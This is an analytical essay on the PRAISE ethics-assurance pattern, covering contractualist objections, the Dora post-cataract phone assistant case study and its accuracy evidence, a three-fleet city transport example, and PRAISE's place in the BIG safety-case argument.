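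Steigleder points out in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right not to be exposed to risk would have implausible consequences, because almost everything people do in a modern society puts others at some risk. The resident's complaint about the police is much narrower, and PRAISE can partly deal with it, since the autonomy module covers consent and the group can bring in further principles at JG5. Even so, the step from an equitable distribution to acceptable use holds only if someone thinks to raise these matters. An explicit goal about rights and the fairness of the decision process would make that step more secure.

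Another difficulty is deciding when to judge a risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many disciplines define risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. A conventional analysis adds up these products for everyone. Contractualists such as Scanlon compare individual objections instead, because no single person suffers the total. But it is unclear how strong an objection is when the harm is only possible.

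Suppose each of the 100,000 pedestrians has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of being seriously injured by a taxi. Before the launch, each has only a weak objection. But on average one person a year will be badly hurt, and that person's objection looks strong. In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), Johann Frick takes the "ex ante" view, that people's claims depend on their prospects beforehand. Korbinian Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that this view has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge "ex post", by how things turn out for people.

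PRAISE looks closer to the ex ante view, because the team records likelihoods before deployment, but Porter and colleagues do not commit to it. The choice of view affects compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of risky but useful practices should receive reasonable compensation. JG3 has a similar gap. It requires only that a group get enough in return for bearing risk, so a taxi service could meet it for pedestrians as a group while an injured pedestrian gets nothing further. A team should therefore add a guaranteed payment for anyone a taxi injures.

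### Compared with what?

Whether an objection is reasonable in Scanlon's sense depends on the alternatives. We have to compare a driver's objection to the taxis with the objections other people would have to keeping the taxis out. None of PRAISE's goals requires this comparison. Some of its example benefits, such as "improved mobility", imply a comparison with the present, but the team never has to ask who would lose if the city did nothing, or whether more buses would achieve the same for less.

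Whether Scanlon's test is applied ex post or ex ante could change the verdict. If the taxis would prevent ten pedestrian deaths a year but nobody could find the money to compensate the drivers, the city should not deploy them under the working assumption at JG3. Applied ex post, Scanlon's test compares a lost livelihood with a lost life, and probably favours the taxis. Applied ex ante, it compares a near-certain loss of livelihood with a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of death for each pedestrian, and might favour the drivers. PRAISE avoids this dispute by favouring the status quo, which is cautious towards people the taxis would harm but not towards people harmed by existing traffic.

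A related York paper offers a partial remedy. In *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023) imagine a city replacing 50 diesel buses with one of three driverless electric fleets: small two- and four-seat cars, a mixture of small cars and buses, or 175 shared shuttles. They score how easily different groups could travel with each fleet, compared with the present buses. The shuttles do well on most measures, but bus drivers would lose their jobs, and disabled people and lone travellers would lose some control over their journeys. They suggest retraining the drivers, letting disabled permit-holders drive into the centre and adding some small cars to the fleet.

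This makes the trade-offs much easier to see. But the paper compares the fleets only with each other on safety and carbon emissions, so it doesn't show that even the best fleet is safer than today's buses. It also doesn't consider electric buses with human drivers, the obvious alternative for a city that mainly wants cleaner air.

### "Undue" limits and "unpalatable" compromises

The justice module relies on the autonomy module to show that the taxis place no undue constraint on anyone's autonomy. But Porter and colleagues leave the meaning of "undue" open to debate and say that the team can reconsider unclear cases at JG3, so the justice module may depend on a claim whose main term is still unsettled. The reasoning becomes circular if the people working on each module expect those working on the other to settle it, but the team can avoid this by treating its first answer as provisional and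 revising the autonomy module afterwards.

McDermid and colleagues offer a clearer order, in which each module applies its own threshold and only the options that pass go on to the justice module. For example, the city might reject the shuttles outright if a woman travelling alone at night cannot choose who shares the vehicle. This stops the team from trading her safety for cheaper fares, though someone still has to set the threshold.

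The test for ending the discussion at JG5 is more worrying. Porter and colleagues say the group reaches equilibrium when nobody has to make "unpalatable compromises" or further adjustments to endorse the distribution. Taken literally, this gives everyone a veto. An operator that considers £5 million for drivers unpalatable can hold out, and a council eager for the taxis may press the drivers to accept less.

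Porter and colleagues warn that parties with "the most powerful voices and the deepest pockets" could dominate. Their safeguards are the independent party, adequate representation of the most vulnerable groups, and the shared aim of acceptability. They add that people who lost out could reasonably reject a decision that powerful parties had dominated. This answers the objection in theory, because the operator cannot reasonably refuse just because it dislikes paying. In practice, somebody must tell the operator so, and the paper does not say who appoints or pays the ethicist, or what happens if the operator ignores the advice.

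McDermid and colleagues instead end the discussion when nobody is inclined to revise their judgements any further. This avoids the word "unpalatable" but still requires everyone to reach a settled view. A better rule would end the discussion when nobody has a reasonable objection left, and would record any remaining refusals with the reasons for them. McDermid and colleagues already suggest recording each stakeholder's position.

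### Goods with no common scale

The worked example valued everything in pounds, but the unease of being filmed, unlike lost wages, isn't already measured in money. If the team valued the pedestrians' loss at £20 instead of £10, their £5 net gain would become a £5 net loss, and no measurement could show which figure was right. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them.

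Analysts have tried to measure health effects in quality-adjusted life years, and all harms in money, but *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, reports critics' objection that these methods rest on controversial value judgements. Kaas and colleagues leave the question of how to make the comparisons to future work, and think all affected stakeholders should have a say in it. The probabilities may also be unreliable. Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that when people treat a decision as having known probabilities, they have usually simplified it.

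The lack of a common scale weakens some steps more than others. The first condition of JG3 can still be applied, because a team can see without measuring anything that drivers get nothing from the taxis. The second is harder to apply because the team must judge whether a benefit is minimal and whether compensation is enough. The team wouldn't need a scale if one option were better in every respect, as McDermid and colleagues would ideally like, but none of their three fleets is. The team must therefore rely on JG5, where people compare unlike things by discussing them. Juries and families do the same, and it is reasonable as long as nobody treats the agreement as a measurement.

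### Who counts as affected

It is unsettled whether supply-chain workers and future generations belong on the list of affected stakeholders, and the answer matters a great deal at JG3. A miner who digs up battery metals in dangerous conditions bears serious risk and may never use a robo-taxi. The taxis may pass if the miner's wages count as a benefit, even where those wages are miserable. Otherwise the taxis fail, as would most products with a battery. Leaving miners off the list avoids this difficulty but makes the claim of acceptability much weaker.

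Future generations raise another problem because they cannot attend a meeting at JG5 or receive compensation now. Someone could speak for them, but they would not have chosen the representatives they are said to trust.

McDermid and colleagues suggest that engineers should deal with concerns that their design can affect and that they can control or influence. Managers would choose the overall concept, and governments would set the rules on matters such as mining and recycling, perhaps with an ethics case for the rules themselves. This division is workable and recognises that a carmaker does not decide where rare earths are mined, though a carmaker can choose its suppliers. If the government never makes its own ethics case, the miner's reasonable objection remains unanswered.

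## What happened when the pattern was used

Porter and colleagues' robo-taxis are imaginary, and the first real system to which anyone applied PRAISE was Dora, a telephone assistant made by the Oxford company Ufonia. Dora phones patients after routine treatment, asks about their symptoms and recommends whether they need to see or speak to a clinician. In 2023 it was most widely used to follow up cataract surgery, a common, low-risk eye operation. Patients need only a phone, with no app or internet connection.

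Hospital staff book patients into a Dora clinic and send Ufonia the list. The software turns each patient's speech into text, classifies the answer and reads out the next question. Ufonia then checks the calls and returns the results to the hospital. Twelve NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England, had commissioned the service by 2023.

### Four workshops

Kaas and colleagues applied PRAISE to Dora in four workshops, each covering different modules. The workshops were semi-structured discussions that used the pattern's goals as an agenda. All six authors had a stake in the result. Kaas, Porter and Habli had devised PRAISE with McDermid, while Ernest Lim, Aisling Higham and Sarah Khavandi worked for Ufonia. The authors called their findings interim and planned more workshops with patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators. No report of those workshops appears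 to have been published.

The team drew on several studies of Dora. In the main one, an ophthalmologist assessed the same patients without knowing Dora's decisions. Dora flagged 94% of the patients the ophthalmologist wanted to review (sensitivity) and cleared 86% of those the ophthalmologist would have discharged (specificity). In a separate acceptability study, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend it. An economic analysis compared 92 Dora follow-ups with 97 standard ones and found a saving of about £2,550.

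The team also had a review of 1,015 consecutive calls. Of the 742 patients who completed the call, 445 (60%) no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. This percentage leaves out the 273 calls that patients missed or did not finish. Dora removed the need for an appointment in 44% of all 1,015 calls.

Before discussing justice, the team held a workshop on transparency, where they listed the unstated assumptions behind their earlier claims and looked for evidence. One assumption was that Dora's consistency would improve patients' health. This step was useful because the team would otherwise have treated unchecked assumptions as findings when they discussed justice.

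### What the team found

The benefits to patients had the best support. Patients found the calls convenient and did not have to travel. Even those who could not use Dora might benefit, because its calls free up appointments. Kaas and colleagues report that in one cataract service the average time to follow-up fell from six weeks "to a target of 3-4 weeks", so it is unclear whether the hospital reached the target.

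The benefits to clinicians were much less certain. Handing routine calls to Dora might reduce burnout and give doctors more time for skilled work. But doctors who see only the difficult cases might burn out faster, and trainees would lose the practice they get from simple calls. Much depends on how the hospital uses the time it saves, which Dora's designers do not control.

The autonomy module produced the most detailed findings.

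| Goal | Patients | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| AG5: no undue nudging | They may change how they speak so that Dora understands them | Uncertain; Dora might affect how they interpret patient data |
| AG6: no deception | Met | Met |
| AG7: responds to what matters | Met; Dora asks about the relevant symptoms | Met |
| AG8: informed consent | Limited; staying on the line implies consent | Generally absent; the trust decides |
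| AG9: ability to intervene | They can hang up | They can intervene before sending the patient list, but less so afterwards |

The last row involves a trade-off. Much of Dora's value comes from being able to phone 80 patients at once, but no doctor can listen to 80 calls and interrupt when one goes wrong.

Clinicians might therefore be blamed for a system they did not choose and can barely control. It was unclear whether a doctor would be liable for wrongly following Dora's recommendation, or for wrongly ignoring it. The team suggested that the limits on patients' autonomy might not be "undue", since patients often have little say in how they receive care. It left open whether the limits on clinicians, who already follow many protocols they did not choose, were undue. Comparing Dora with normal practice in this way can show that it makes things no worse without showing that normal practice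 is acceptable.

In the justice module, the team found no clear breach of the conditions on combinations of roles, but only by assuming that the limits were not undue. They also worried that Dora could entrench disadvantages for people whose first language is not English, who have complicated needs, or who are uncomfortable on the phone.

They proposed several adjustments:

- Offer patients a call from a human instead, or a number to ring with concerns.
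- Reinvest some of the hospital's or Ufonia's gains in staff and infrastructure.
- Make clear who is responsible when something goes wrong, and press for laws that settle it.
- Give clinicians support and training so that they share in the benefits.
- Build in ways to opt out that don't depend on technology, and explain the service better to patients and staff.

These are sensible proposals, but the justice module requires that the people they would affect discuss them, and this had not yet happened. Higham and Lim are ophthalmologists and could speak from clinical experience, but they also worked for the company selling the product.

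### Later evidence on Dora

The accuracy figures were unpublished when the team used them. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2024) later published the full study of 202 patients, *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*, with the same figures of 94% and 86%. The supervising specialist was worried about four patients whom Dora would have discharged, but none needed further review when someone called them back. Dora was weaker on one important symptom, problems with vision, catching only 67% of those the specialists considered significant.

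The two specialists, Higham and Lim, did not see Dora's decisions, which reduces the risk of bias, but they based their own decisions on the same calls. The study therefore shows that Dora usually interprets a conversation as a specialist would. It is weaker evidence that a specialist who held a separate conversation would have reached the same decision.

*Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a Dutch trial that tested this directly. One week after surgery, patients received both a call from a Dutch version of Dora and an ordinary call from a clinician. The clinicians had concerns about only one of 87 patients. Dora flagged that patient too, so its sensitivity was 100%, but this was based on a single case. Dora also flagged 50 of the other 86 patients, giving a specificity of 42%. When a clinician judged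 recordings of Dora's calls instead, the specificity was 79%.

At four weeks, Dora missed four patients whose treatment changed after a hospital visit. Three had no symptoms, and their complications were found only when a doctor examined the eye through a microscope, so a human caller would probably have missed them too. Dora was designed to be cautious, and the Dutch version relied on machine translation, so the results may not apply to the English one. If they did, Dora would free up less of clinicians' time than the 2023 figures suggest, and a team using PRAISE would have to revise several entries in its benefits matrix.

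The published study also provides little evidence about fairness to some of the patients workshop participants had worried about, because it excluded people with hearing impairments or cognitive difficulties and those who did not speak fluent English. The cost saving, £35.18 per patient in staff time, came from a comparison with face-to-face appointments at Imperial College Healthcare in London. Oxford's hospitals, the other site, had no routine follow-up appointment for Dora to replace.

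Dora is still in use. Optician's *AI tool frees up clinicians' time* reported that nine trusts used it for cataract follow-up, with more than 12,000 calls in a year. According to *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the English version follows a fixed protocol, and a clinician reviews its recommendation. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London is planning a trial in ten languages, in which a large language model will handle the conversation and fixed rules will still determine the recommendation.

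To prepare for the trial, Sevgi and colleagues played a sample call to seven Turkish-speaking adults in May 2025. They wanted slower speech and proof that the call was genuine, such as their hospital number. They thought Dora was suitable only for routine matters. Several valued the chance to discuss their health without a relative or interpreter listening. The York and Ufonia team had recorded language as a source of disadvantage but had not identified this possible gain in privacy, which suggests how much the planned workshops with patients might have added.

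### Three tests of effectiveness

Porter and colleagues proposed three tests of whether PRAISE is effective: whether people can use it in practice, whether it finds issues that other methods miss, and whether it leads to concrete changes.

Judging by the Dora study, PRAISE partly passes the first test. A small team worked through all the modules in four workshops and produced specific proposals. However, half of the team had helped devise the pattern, and the team still found it "challenging to apply". They published a summary table but no completed GSN diagram or matrices, so an outsider cannot check the argument step by step or use it as a model. They also left out environmental damage to keep the work manageable. The pattern would be much harder to apply in a hospital trust with no philosopher on its staff.

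On the second test, Kaas and colleagues say that using the pattern brought up issues, such as clinicians' autonomy, that people might otherwise have overlooked. This is plausible, since the NHS standards that apply to Dora concern clinical safety and give no reason to ask whether doctors consented. But Habli and Porter had already published a paper on accountability for clinical AI in 2020, so they may have spotted the blame problem without the pattern. No second team assessed Dora with another method for comparison. The best evidence that PRAISE itself helped is the finding about burnout, because its separate benefit and harm modules led the team to ask whether less routine work could also hurt clinicians.

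The third test is unmet because the study proposed changes but did not show that Ufonia or any hospital had made them. The multilingual trial would address one of the concerns, and Lim and Higham are involved in both projects, but Sevgi and colleagues attribute the trial to NHS guidance and wider worries about health inequality. The workshops may have influenced it, but there is no evidence that they did.

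### Three fleets for one city

The other extended use of PRAISE is a thought experiment in which McDermid and colleagues use the pattern to choose between three electric fleets for an imaginary city. The robo-taxi example is about whether one service is acceptable, and it has no completed summary tables. McDermid and colleagues fill these in for benefits, harms and autonomy. The table below gives a selection of their entries, with transport compared to the present buses.

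| | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 500 small cars | 250 small cars, 25 buses | 175 shared shuttles |
| Safety rank | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Carbon dioxide per day | 11,250 kg | 21,750 kg | 11,500 kg |
| Transport for lone travellers | Much better | Better | Same |
| Transport for large families | Much worse | Worse | Better |
| Lone travellers' control over journeys | Much better | Better | Worse |
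| Bus drivers' employment | Much worse | Worse | Much worse |

A government limit on emissions can affect the choice of fleet. Fleet B emits an average of 87 grams of carbon dioxide for each kilometre a passenger travels. A limit of 50 grams would rule it out before anyone discussed justice, but a limit of 100 grams would keep it in, even though its buses, taken alone, emit 150 grams.

The tables also show how easily a team can measure the wrong thing. The safety ranking is based on crash-test scores for each type of vehicle, and buses score badly because they are heavy. But the paper estimates that a bus carries 20 people on average and a shuttle carries five, so shuttles would have to drive four times as far to move the same number of passengers. The risk to pedestrians depends on the chance of being hit as well as the damage done by each collision, so allowing for distance might change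 the ranking.

McDermid and colleagues count employment as a benefit, so the drivers' lost jobs appear as a reduced benefit instead of a harm. They still notice the drivers' position, but the justice module is used to find groups that bear only risk, and a less careful team might miss the drivers because their loss was in the wrong table.

The ratings from "much better" to "much worse" are the researchers' own judgements, and no real passengers or drivers took part. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that they did not illustrate how people would reach reflective equilibrium, the part of PRAISE that most needs a demonstration. The example is a better guide to organising evidence than the robo-taxi example, but it adds little on how people with conflicting interests would come to agree.

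### PRAISE inside the BIG argument

In March 2025 York gave PRAISE a larger role. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, made it the top layer of an argument about a whole AI system. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The argument is meant to balance safety against other ethical concerns, integrate the social and technical reasoning, and stay grounded in established safety practice. It has three main layers:

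- PRAISE addresses whether the use of the system is ethically acceptable.
- SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) addresses whether the whole system is safe in the place where it will operate.
- AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) addresses whether a model trained for a particular task meets the safety requirements that the system places on it. For a general-purpose model, other evidence about its capabilities and safeguards takes the place of AMLAS.

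The BIG argument fills a gap in PRAISE, whose harm module requires a team to control hazards but doesn't explain how to engineer a safe machine. In it, requirements pass down from the ethical layer to the system and the model, and evidence passes back up.

Turning a principle into something an engineer can build and test is the hard part. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that helps people get dressed, using rules based on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. Such a rule typically states the system's default behaviour and what would override it. As an invented example, respect for autonomy might become the rule "when the user says stop, stop at once, unless they are off balance, in which case steady them first".

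At the system level, the engineers must now show that the robot can stop quickly and can tell when someone is about to fall. At the model level, they must show that its speech recognition reliably picks up the word "stop", including from someone whose speech is slurred after a stroke. If tests show that it often fails for those users, the problem goes back to the PRAISE argument, because they bear more risk and have less control than other users.

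The BIG paper says that few methods exist for turning norms into requirements. SLEEC rules also suit some parts of PRAISE better than others. They can govern what the robot does in a bedroom, but no rule for the robot can determine whether poorer people will be able to afford it or whether care workers will lose their jobs. Those questions belong to the justice module, and people outside the engineering team will have to answer many of them.

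Teams may also do the lower layers thoroughly and the top one badly, because engineers have much more experience of testing brakes and software than of negotiating what counts as a fair distribution. A case with 200 pages on the model and three on justice might look complete. The BIG argument at least makes the imbalance visible, because its technical layers exist to support an ethical claim.

Dora would be a good test of the whole structure. AMLAS suits the parts of the English version that Ufonia trained for a narrow task. The planned multilingual version uses a large language model for open-ended conversation, so its makers would need evidence of how a general-purpose model behaves with worried patients in ten languages. They would also have to revisit the ethical layer, since the new version may serve people the English one left out.

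### Use outside York

The *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* web page of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy describes the pattern as a possible "gold standard" for ethics assurance, but lists only one application, Dora. No use or detailed critique of PRAISE independent of York appears to have been published by late 2026.

The documentation for the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, recommends the PRAISE paper as further reading. But Habli, Kaas and Porter also helped write the platform's report on digital health, so the recommendation hardly counts as independent adoption.

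Like PRAISE, *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable argument templates. It sorts arguments into five types, one of which is normative, concerning what ought to be done. Ethical reasoning is one option among several in that scheme, whereas the BIG argument puts an ethical argument at the top of every safety case.
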